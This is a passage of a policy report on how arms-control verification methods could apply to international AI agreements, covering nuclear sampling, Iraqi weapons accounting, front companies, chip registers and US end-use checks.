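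The cloths still picked up particles of enriched uranium. In October, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop between 1998 and 2002. The particles showed what kind of uranium had reached the workshop, but not who had enriched it. Iran had imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that much of the highly enriched uranium was consistent with contamination from Pakistan.

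A similar thing happened at Turquzabad, a district near Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced in September 2018 that Iran was storing nuclear equipment in a warehouse there. Iran said the place was a carpet-cleaning business, but satellite images showed that it had been removing containers from the site. When inspectors took samples in February 2019, the containers had gone, but particles of processed uranium remained. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there until 2018, but it could not say where the containers were.

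The hosts designed these disguises for the inspections they expected. Fresh walls and an empty warehouse can satisfy a visitor who only looks around, but a clean-up has to be almost perfect to defeat sampling. Removing 99.9% of a million particles still leaves a thousand, and the host does not know where they are.

Sampling also depends on knowing where to sample. An opposition group identified Kalaye Electric, Israeli intelligence found Turquzabad, and defectors pointed to Biopreparat. Inspectors then used physical evidence to test those claims.

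### How the Additional Protocol widened access

Under the older safeguards agreements, routine inspectors went to agreed points inside declared facilities. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but this amounted to a public accusation, and the state could refuse, as North Korea did.

The IAEA's 1997 model agreement, the Additional Protocol, made wider access more routine. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere to resolve a question. The state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict a route to protect its secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

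Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol in the spring of 2003, so it could delay sampling at Kalaye Electric while builders worked on the site. By 2019 it was applying the protocol provisionally, which gave inspectors a legal basis for sampling at Turquzabad, but Iran emptied the warehouse before they took samples. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea never has, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

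### What does a finished computation leave behind?

A verifier of AI chips could copy the protocol's access rules but would have no equivalent of the cotton cloth. A chip that trained a forbidden model last year looks the same as one that forecast the weather. New work overwrites the chip's working memory, which also loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Someone could carry the finished model out of the building on a small portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

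Short-notice inspections are less effective for computing than for uranium. A host with 24 hours' warning cannot reliably remove every uranium particle from a workshop, but it can wipe the drives and replace a prohibited computation with a permitted one.

Running chips leaves some traces. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at about 10 megawatts would use 21,600 megawatt-hours, which should appear in the electricity company's records. Transistors also slow down slightly with use, and engineers have measured this slowdown to detect old chips that dealers were selling as new. An inspector might use the same method to challenge a claim that chips had sat unused in storage. But neither the electricity use nor the wear would show which program the chips had run.

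An operator can create a better record by sending the verifier a short cryptographic summary of each day's logs. If the operator later changes even one character of the logs, they will no longer match the summary. But a match does not prove that the original logs were accurate or complete.

| Record of past computing | What it could show | How the host could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | How much power the site drew, and when | Altering the meter, or using its own generators |
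| Network logs | When data moved, and how much | Deleting or rewriting the logs |
| Wear on chips and drives | Roughly how heavily someone used them | Replacing the worn parts |
| Cryptographic commitments | The exact logs that existed on a given day | Leaving work out of the logs |

A private company would find some of these records difficult to falsify because its electricity supplier and network provider keep their own copies, but a state might control both providers. Uranium particles settled at Kalaye Electric regardless of what Iran wanted, whereas a data centre's most informative records exist only if someone arranges beforehand to keep them. The collection of commitments under a verification agreement would therefore have to start before the computing being checked. Checks on earlier computing would depend largely on other people's records and on staff who were willing to talk.

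### Pipes, cables and spare capacity

A building's power supply and cooling may be better evidence of hidden computing than the computers themselves. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, so a hidden hall of chips needs thick cables and a great deal of cooling. Carrying away 10 megawatts with water that warms by 10°C takes about 240 litres of water a second. That much heat would be hard to reconcile with a declared load of one megawatt. An inspector could measure it with two thermometers and a flow meter clamped to the outside of a pipe, without touching a server or learning anything about customers' work.

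The blast chamber at Obolensk supports this argument, since the hosts could not make it look like part of an ordinary medical laboratory. Dimona is a reason not to rely on the argument too much, because the hosts there had explanations for what the team saw. The 1964 team recorded that the reactor had three cooling loops, each able to remove about 13 megawatts. Two were enough for the declared 26 megawatts, and the hosts called the third a spare. Running all three would have allowed about 39 megawatts. The hosts said this was impossible because the water pressure would lift the fuel, but the team noted that fairly simple design changes might solve the problem. The team also found that Israel was building the capacity to produce five or six times as much uranium as the reactor needed. The hosts gave reasons for this too, including the size of the equipment on the market.

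Data centre operators have equally good reasons for extra capacity. Many install two complete sets of power equipment so that either can carry the whole load if the other fails, and others build for chips they plan to buy later. If an inspector finds twice the declared capacity, the operator may only be cautious. To check whether the extra capacity is being used, the inspector could leave sealed meters on the cables and pipes for several months, or seal the switches that bring spare equipment into use.

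Such measurements can expose chips that are running now or will run later, but they reveal little about what happened before the meters were installed. They also require access that the visitors to Dimona did not have. An agreement would need to give inspectors the building plans and let them bring instruments, choose which rooms to enter, and stay long enough to trace each large cable and pipe to its end.

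## Can supplier records reveal stocks that were never declared?

A government hiding a weapons programme can renovate its own workshops, but it cannot easily change its foreign suppliers' records. UN inspectors used this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) until 1999 and then for its successor, UNMOVIC. Iraq gave them incomplete declarations and destroyed many weapons in secret, so the inspectors asked other governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq.

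With the answers, the inspectors could draw up material balances, as the Americans had at Dimona, without relying only on the host's figures.

### Accounting for 819 missiles

Iraq bought 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union before 1989. In April 1991 it secretly kept about two-thirds of those it had left. It admitted this in March 1992 but said it had destroyed the hidden missiles the previous summer.

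The supplier gave inspectors its delivery data, including the serial numbers of engines and other parts. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains of the missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed, and laboratories analysed them. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) sets out the resulting balance.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
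|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Used in the Iran–Iraq War | 516 | Iraqi documents. Independent sources confirmed some firings |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents. Independent sources confirmed some tests |
| Used in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents. Independent sources confirmed nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors were present |
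| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Inspectors identified engine remains from 83 |

In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819 missiles. But inspectors had watched the destruction or identified the remains of only 131, about 16%. For the other 686 they relied on Iraqi documents, which outside sources partly confirmed. The Soviet data established the total, so Iraq could hide a missile only by giving a false account of what had happened to it.

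One seller's records also leave out anything that came from elsewhere. UNSCOM had no evidence of a second foreign supplier, but an Iraqi inventory of destroyed missiles also listed seven that Iraq had built itself. Inspectors found no remains of these seven and could not use the Soviet data to account for them.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, recovered an Iraqi list that traced the missiles by serial number and accounted for 816 of them. Iraqi officials had apparently based their declaration to the UN on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, without matching the serial numbers.

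One of the three missiles was unexplained because Iraqi records listed the wrong engine for a test flight in December 1990. The remains of the listed engine, which had never been fired, turned up among the destroyed missiles. Another case depended on a nozzle with an illegible serial number, which inspectors could not find when they rechecked the debris in 1996.

### Growth medium and the animal feed factory

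Until July 1995 Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. It said Al Hakam, a plant in the desert about 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad, was for making single-cell protein, an animal feed produced from microbes. Inspectors who visited in September 1991 noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak business case. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed the plant had too little protection against leaks to handle dangerous germs.

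Import records gave inspectors better evidence. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes how inspectors used original packaging found in Iraq to identify a foreign supplier of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. The supplier told them which kinds it had sold to Iraq and how much.

In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq reported that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the agency had bought almost 200 years' supply. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

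Iraq called the order a one-off mistake made on behalf of the health ministry. But the medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospital laboratories normally buy packets of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening. The types ordered were suited to producing anthrax and botulinum, and did not include those that hospitals used most. The health ministry had also kept placing its own small orders, including a few kilograms of two types just months after the agency had bought more than two tonnes of the same types.

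Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to areas without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also presented delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but still denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, defected. Iraq then acknowledged that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and that a vaccine plant and an agricultural research centre had also made biological agents. Inspectors had been visiting the vaccine plant since 1991 and had judged it legitimate. The evidence about growth medium had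 been enough to expose Iraq's main lie, but not to identify the other sites where Iraq had used the medium.

Inspectors who looked only at Al Hakam's current work could have been misled, because Iraq had begun setting up the civilian production it used as a cover story. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* says that after the war, engineers there started building a production line for biological pesticide and laid foundations for a large protein plant. The 1988 imports were evidence of what Iraq had been doing before that construction began.

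### How "unaccounted for" came to mean "hidden"

Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, and nobody could fully account for them afterward. Iraq later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove anything. Inspectors could dig up fragments, but many were too badly damaged to count.

New evidence sometimes made a gap larger. In July 1998 inspectors found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the document was right, Iraq could have had about 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than inspectors thought.

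The inspectors were careful about what they concluded from such gaps. In 1999 UNSCOM warned that it had often started from Iraq's declared totals without being able to verify them. It offered no balance for biological weapons because neither side of the account was reliable. In early 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the inspectors' reports neither claimed nor ruled out that banned weapons remained in Iraq (quoted by openDemocracy). Just before the war, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) listed the gaps as unresolved.

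Political leaders drew firmer conclusions. In January 2003 the US president, George W. Bush, said that Iraq had not accounted for enough material to produce over 25,000 litres of anthrax. In a speech in March, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, listed anthrax and up to 6,500 chemical munitions as unaccounted for, and called it "palpably absurd" to claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons on its own. US intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The invasion began two days after Blair's speech. RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) notes that these weapons were the main reason both governments gave for it.

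Blair was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991 as well.

The error came partly from misread gaps in the records and partly from false informants whom intelligence agencies had believed. Iraq's earlier lies also gave everyone good reason for suspicion. But the missing records were poor evidence that the weapons still existed. Iraq would have lacked proof of destruction whether it had kept the weapons or, as actually happened, destroyed them in secret. Because missing records were equally likely in either case, someone who had thought there was a 50% chance of hidden weapons should have stayed at 50% after learning that the records were missing.

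The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, criticised the assumption that Iraq could have given a complete and consistent account if it had wanted to. It pointed out that the Pentagon struggles to keep track of its own money and equipment in peacetime.

Some gaps turned out to reflect real cheating. A former worker in the biological programme told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of supposedly lost growth medium had gone into making undeclared anthrax. If so, Iraq had lied about its pre-1991 production, but this did not mean it still had the anthrax in 2003.

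Inspectors also had good reason to keep looking for missing weapons. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and argued that the agent would have decayed. But inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site in 1997 and 1998, and the agent was still 94% to 97% pure.

### Why the error grows with throughput

Nuclear inspectors call a gap in a plant's books "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and calculate it for a set period:

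MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 480 and has 115 left according to its instruments. It should have 120, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kilograms. Someone may have stolen the 5 kilograms, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly wrong.

Measurement error usually grows with the amount of material a plant handles. At 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, which is ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. If the standard deviation is 80 kilograms and inspectors raise the alarm at three standard deviations, a loss has to reach 240 kilograms before they have an even chance of detecting it.

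The operator can reduce the error in each balance by closing the books more often. One month's throughput is about 667 kilograms, and 1% of that is less than 7 kilograms, so a sudden theft is easier to notice. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the yearly error is about 23 kilograms. But if an instrument reads 1% low all year, the errors add up to 80 kilograms, so a slow theft is easier to hide at a plant with a badly calibrated instrument.

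In 2003 Japan reported a gap of this kind at its Tokai reprocessing plant, where 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of the total, was unaccounted for in the plant's records over 25 years. Officials recalculated and reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, mainly because more plutonium had gone into waste or decayed than they had thought.

### A material balance for AI chips

Inspectors can count chips, so they avoid most of this measurement error. Chips also have serial numbers, as the Soviet missiles did, and most advanced chips come from a few factories. They don't multiply either, whereas UNMOVIC points out that a single vial of bacteria can be enough to produce a large stock of biological agent.

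The main errors come from the records. Suppose a country should have 10 million AI chips and inspectors can find only 99% of them, which leaves a gap of 100,000 chips. If the inspectors are worried about secret clusters of 10,000 chips, the gap is ten times the amount that matters, as in the plutonium example. It is more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s.

But an inspector with a full list of serial numbers would know which 100,000 chips were missing and who had them last. Suppose 45,000 turn out to be in transit, 20,000 went back to the manufacturer under warranty and 15,000 were scrapped without a report. This leaves 20,000 to investigate, enough for two secret clusters of 10,000 each. Announcing that the country had hidden 20,000 chips would still be wrong, because some of the records for those chips may also be faulty.

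Serial numbers also prevent errors from cancelling out. If a country hides 50,000 registered chips but shows inspectors 50,000 that nobody recorded, the total looks correct. Only comparing serial numbers chip by chip reveals the substitution.

| Source of error | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| Owners scrap chips without reporting it | Honest owners appear to be missing chips |
| The manufacturer records a warranty replacement as a new sale | The country appears to have received more chips than it did |
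| Owners sell used chips abroad without reporting it | The country appears to be missing chips, and its neighbour has chips that nobody is looking for |
| Nobody recorded the older stock | Hidden old chips never appear as missing |
| A domestic factory reports too little output | Hidden new chips never appear as missing |

The last two errors are more dangerous than the others because they leave no discrepancy to investigate. An inspector would find that the accounts balanced, as the 1966 visitors to Dimona did when Israel's records left out a shipment of uranium.

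Factories are also harder to audit than warehouses, because many newly made chips fail testing and are scrapped. If a factory reports that 60% of its chips work when 61% do, then for every 10 million chips it records as good, it records about 167,000 working chips as scrap. To detect this, inspectors would have to watch the testing or count the rejects.

Inspectors could also count a part that every chip needs. In Iraq, UNSCOM asked what had happened to the parachute tails of one type of chemical bomb, because Iraq could not have made more of these bombs than it had tails. AI chips need stacks of high-speed memory, which come mainly from three companies. An H100 uses five stacks, so a factory with five million stacks can make at most a million H100s. This limit would be less useful for checking a country that had stockpiled memory or made its own.

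### How many chips are there?

No public source has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million includes 4.5 million without a known owner. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies that have no reason to publish their purchases. But 4.5 million is far more than any estimate of smuggled chips, so a public estimate of this kind can't reveal even a large secret stock.

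Production figures can be confusing because companies count chips differently. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. Each Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon, and Nvidia had begun to call each piece a GPU. If he was counting that way, six million GPUs meant three million packages. An inspector who expected six million packages would think half had disappeared. Any agreement would have to define what counts as one chip.

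Estimates of Chinese production vary more. In June 2025 the official in charge of US export controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported plans that implied about 300,000 of Huawei's main model alone.

Even China's domestic chips partly depended on a foreign factory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than two million pieces of TSMC-made silicon for its AI chips. TSMC's production records would have included this silicon, but under another customer's name.

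### Proposals for a chip register

Several researchers have proposed a register that would record chips from the factory onwards. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners as part of a system for monitoring large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international register to which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer.

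Scher and Thiergart also think following chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread a training run across many small sites, none of which would stand out.

The UN tried something similar in Iraq. From 1996, exporters and Iraq had to notify it of sales of equipment and materials that Iraq could use for weapons. After inspectors left at the end of 1998, Iraq sent no notifications for nearly four years, although exporters continued to send theirs. During that time Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies without UN authorisation. UNMOVIC concluded that notifications worked only when combined with inspections and effective export controls in every supplier country. A chip register would have the same weakness if one manufacturer or transit country refused to take part.

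Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. A register would show how many chips each company was buying, which could reveal its plans to competitors. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. Some of Iraq's former suppliers would not describe what they had sold. Governments shared their most sensitive records with UNMOVIC and its predecessor only once they were satisfied that the inspectors could keep them secret.

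Manufacturers could limit what they disclose by giving inspectors a total for each country and keeping customers' names sealed unless a discrepancy appeared. Inspectors could also check serial numbers against an encrypted list that showed only whether a chip was on it. But they would need names eventually, because a missing chip is hard to trace without knowing who bought it.

Inspectors have their own reason to keep the register secret from the country they are inspecting. Iraq knew that the UN had obtained supplier records, but not which ones. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq therefore often volunteered information about purchases and named suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of. If Iraq had seen the records, it could have declared only the purchases in them.

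Chips sold before a register began would be the hardest to include. Their share of all chips ever made would shrink quickly if production kept growing. If output doubled every year, it would fall to half after one year and an eighth after three. But the number of old chips would fall only as they wore out, and 20 million of them would be enough for many secret clusters.

A treaty could give owners a few months to register old chips without penalty and treat any unregistered chips found later as a violation. Someone who wanted a secret cluster would still have reason not to register, so inspectors would have to compare the registrations with old sales records. Those records may not last, because US rules require exporters to keep them for only five years. The first H100s went on sale in late 2022, so companies could lawfully begin to discard the earliest H100 sales records in late 2027.

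## How do front companies pass end-use checks?

Sales records identify a chip's buyer only by the name the buyer gave. A front company poses as the buyer or end user on someone else's behalf, and it supplies a real name, a real address and usually a real bank account. The sales record can then be accurate in every detail except who will use the chips.

### From licence to resale

If goods need an export licence, the seller applies to its government and names the buyer, the end user and the purpose. The buyer signs an end-user statement, promising to use the goods as described and not to pass them to anyone barred from having them. Shipping papers record what left the country and where it went. If the buyer later resells the goods, the records of that sale stay in the buyer's files abroad, where the original seller rarely sees them.

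A front company lies in the end-user statement and hides the resale. The licensing officer sees a permitted buyer in a permitted country, and the shipping papers agree, because the goods really do go there first. Some fronts avoid the licensing officer altogether by buying goods that need no licence for their country. Most microchips need one only for a few destinations, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Kossek and Stewart (2024) note in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*

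### The Khan network's workshop in Malaysia

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons and later sold the technology abroad. Libya approached him in 1997. It planned a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* from the London defence think tank RUSI. Khan's network ordered many of these parts from companies that didn't know what they were making.

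Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, offered a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian workshop with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told SCOPE that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades that needed no export licence, machined it into 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

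Tahir also sent SCOPE a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, who took back the drawings whenever a component was finished and erased the copies on the workshop's computers. Tinner said he did this to protect trade secrets, and the staff accepted the explanation. When he left in October 2003, he took a hard disk and his personnel file.

The paperwork named several firms in Dubai. The Washington Times (2004) reported that SCOPE's parent company said the $3.4 million contract was with Gulf Technical Industries, which never explained what the components were for. The police found that the four shipments went to another firm, Aryash Trading Company. They found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to Gulf Technical, for goods that Tinner had redirected to a third firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. None of SCOPE's papers mentioned Libya. A careful reviewer might have asked why the buyer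 and the recipient had different names, although trading firms often have innocent reasons for this.

Inspecting the components would not have settled whether they were for centrifuges. The police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's nuclear experts, who could not confirm that they came from centrifuges and said they might fit "many industrial or home components". The police also concluded that SCOPE's managers had known nothing, but that finding deserves some caution because the prime minister's son was a leading shareholder in SCOPE's parent company.

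### What intelligence added

American and British agencies started with the people in the network. They followed its transactions, recorded its members' conversations and tracked a shipment from Malaysia to Dubai, according to Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*. Sanger and Bonner, of The New York Times, reported that the CIA had also penetrated the workshop. The containers left Dubai on the BBC China, a German-owned ship whose manifest listed used machine parts. German and Italian authorities diverted the ship to Taranto, Italy, where they removed five containers on 4 October 2003.

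The containers held about 25,000 components, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needed one casing, there were enough casings for about 22% of Libya's planned plant. A customs officer who opened a crate at random would have seen aluminium parts that roughly matched the label. The agencies knew the parts came from Khan's network and were going to Libya, but the shipping papers mentioned neither fact.

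The governments were slow to act on what they knew because they wanted to learn more about the network. By April 2000 British intelligence had linked Khan to sales of enrichment equipment to a customer it believed was Libya, and by 2002 it knew about production in Malaysia. Three shipments left the Malaysian workshop before the one the governments stopped. Tahir claimed that the BBC China also carried a Turkish supplier's equipment, which nobody seized, and that more electrical equipment reached Libya through Dubai two weeks later. If he was right, the agencies either missed these consignments or chose to let them through.

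### Western electronics in Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other governments restricted exports of goods that Russia needed for weapons. They eventually agreed on a common list of 50 types of high-priority goods, including microchips and machine tools. Trading firms in other countries soon began to supply Russia with Western products that the manufacturers no longer sold there.

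Re: Russia (2023) reported that small companies, many of them founded after the invasion of Ukraine, handled most of the large chip shipments to Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022. One of them, Agu Information Technology, opened in April 2022 and shipped more than 60,000 Intel chips worth about $18.7 million, according to eeNews Europe's *Chinese firms breaking Russian embargo with US chips*. Other firms had little visible connection to electronics. Reuters' *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022) describes a Turkish textile trader that had recently moved into wholesale electronics, and a Russian importer whose registered address was a house in a forest.

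Economists look for rerouting by comparing what a country imports with what it exports. In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) linked countries' purchases of each product from the EU to their sales of the same product to Russia. Direct EU exports fell sharply, while China, India and Turkey sold Russia more of the same kinds of goods. The ifo Institute, a German research body, estimated that 36% of the restricted European military goods still reaching Russia went through Turkey, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the United Arab Emirates (osna.fm, *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds*).

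Such comparisons work best for countries that used to trade little in a product. In the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found a rise in Western exports of network equipment to Russia's customs-union partners, such as Kazakhstan. But they could not tell how much of the trade with Hong Kong, Turkey or the Emirates was evasion, because those places import so much for other customers. Trade statistics would have the same weakness with AI servers, because a country that imports thousands for its own data centres could pass on a few hundred without noticeably changing its figures.

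### How far did enforcement cut the flow?

In *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues (2026) estimate that the EU's bans raised trade costs by only 19% at first. Direct exports stopped once the EU closed gaps in its rules, but goods continued to reach Russia through other countries. In early 2024, stronger enforcement and pressure on those countries cut exports to 8% of their pre-war level. The threat of American penalties on foreign firms also helped curb rerouting through India that year, according to the KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research centre.

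Risinger and Hilgenstock found a smaller fall, though still of more than half, in Russia's imports of the 50 high-priority types of goods from all suppliers. The fall was probably smaller in part because Chinese products replaced some European ones. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75–85%. In two important categories of chip, Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers, which could mean that Western chips were still arriving indirectly.

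By 2025 Russia was also paying China about four times as much for these goods as China's other customers paid. Across all suppliers, however, its premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war, so it could still afford evasion.

Risinger and Hilgenstock had to rely on other countries' export figures, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. Kossek and Stewart found that Russian customs records differed greatly from such figures for the most sensitive chips. Other countries' reported exports of these chips to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level. The Russian records showed imports reaching almost $300 million in December 2022, compared with $50–150 million a month in 2020 and 2021. The total weight fell slightly, so higher prices explain at least part of the rise. Still, the true fall in chip imports may have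 been smaller than the export figures suggest.

### How US end-use checks work

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can visit a buyer before approving a licence or after the goods arrive. It made 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it was unlikely to visit a front company before deciding on its application.

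Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. Only 11 of these officers were abroad in 2025, according to a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. If all 11 worked the whole year, each averaged about 147 checks, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. The bureau planned to increase its overseas enforcement in 2026. Its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2025 that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

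Analysts in Washington choose which sales to check. They then notify the company, the host government or both, and officers arrange the visit through the embassy. US officials need permission to enter a foreign company's premises. In China, they arrange visits through the commerce ministry. When they visited Megaspeed in 2025, Singaporean law enforcement accompanied them. The notice that lets an honest buyer find its records also gives a front company time to rent an office, borrow equipment or, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, prepare replicas.

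After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or could not be found. If the bureau cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the firm on a public Unverified List. Sellers can then no longer use licence exemptions for that firm, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence.

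A front company can earn a favourable rating by showing the officer the actual goods, if the visit takes place before it resells them. Distributors of small components are also hard to check, because they can say they have already sold the parts to ordinary customers. A data centre operator should still have its servers a year later, so a second visit would be a much better test.

### What the auditors found

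The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) audited how the bureau enforced its controls on Russia and Belarus. Officers carried out 676 checks related mainly to those two countries in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, and the auditors examined 157 of them. Officials rated 80% of the 676 checks favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified. These shares do not measure how common cheating is, because analysts try to choose suspicious sales to check. For comparison, just under a third of the State Department's checks on arms exports were unfavourable in 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

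The bureau often failed to act on unverified checks. It put a company on the Unverified List after only eight of the 94. In one case, a company had not replied to the officer and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. For 15 of the 94 checks, staff never added the company to an internal watch list, and for another 23 they took more than a year to add it.

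The auditors also found problems with how analysts chose their targets. Analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and most of those interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's main guidance. One looked at sales from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years, long enough for a buyer to have legitimately replaced an AI server.

Officials made 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, about one for every 10,000 exports. If they had chosen exports at random, a front company receiving 100 shipments would have had about a 1% chance of a visit. Officials do not choose at random, and most exports are probably harmless, so suspicious buyers face a higher chance. A separate audit of exports to China and Hong Kong, also by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), found that 99 of 642 checks from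 2020 to 2024 were still open, and that officers had never carried out 23 of them. The bureau's managers learned of this from the audit.

### Warning signs in a buyer of AI servers

Several warning signs recur in the Khan, Russian and AI chip cases. All of them can have innocent explanations.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Question for a buyer of AI servers | Possible innocent explanation |
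|---|---|---|---|
| Recent incorporation | A firm started in April 2022 shipped $18.7 million of Intel chips to Russia | Who runs the firm, and what did they run before? | It is a start-up. xAI was little more than a year old when it began running about 100,000 chips in 2024 |
| No matching business | A textile trader became an electronics wholesaler | Does it have engineers, customers and a fast network connection? | It changed trades. CoreWeave mined cryptocurrency before it rented out AI chips |
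| Orders larger than premises or power supply | Super Micro's pass-through buyer allegedly needed false leases | How much power has the electricity company connected? | Its data centre is still under construction |
| Payment by third parties | Hong Kong traders routed payments as well as goods for Russia | Who is paying, and does the payer have links to a barred customer? | A bank or leasing company is financing the servers |
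| Delivery to another firm | Parts for one Dubai company went to another | Is the delivery address the data centre? | A contractor is installing the servers |

Power supply is probably the most useful thing to check when a buyer orders AI servers, because the seller can confirm it with someone other than the buyer. One megawatt can run about 1,000 H100s, or 125 eight-chip servers. A buyer with one megawatt that orders 1,000 servers should be able to explain where the other 875 will go. Confirmation from the electric utility is stronger evidence than a lease from the buyer, although a corrupt utility or a government could falsify the confirmation too.

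A company's age is a weaker sign of whether it is a front. Tahir's family business in Dubai dated from 1980, and Bush described its computer company as a front for the Khan network. A smuggler can also buy an old company that has stopped trading.

Nobody has published figures on how well these signs predict diversion. The known examples come from firms that investigators caught, and we don't know how many honest firms have the same features. Suppose 1% of 10,000 buyers are fronts, and 60% of fronts but only 10% of honest buyers are new companies. A check on age would flag 60 fronts and 990 honest firms. Now suppose half of the fronts, but only 2% of the honest buyers, order more servers than they can power. If the two signs are independent, 30 fronts and about 20 honest firms would show both. Investigating only firms with both signs would spare nearly all the honest new firms, but it would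 miss 70 of the 100 fronts.

### Honest buyers and cheap replacements

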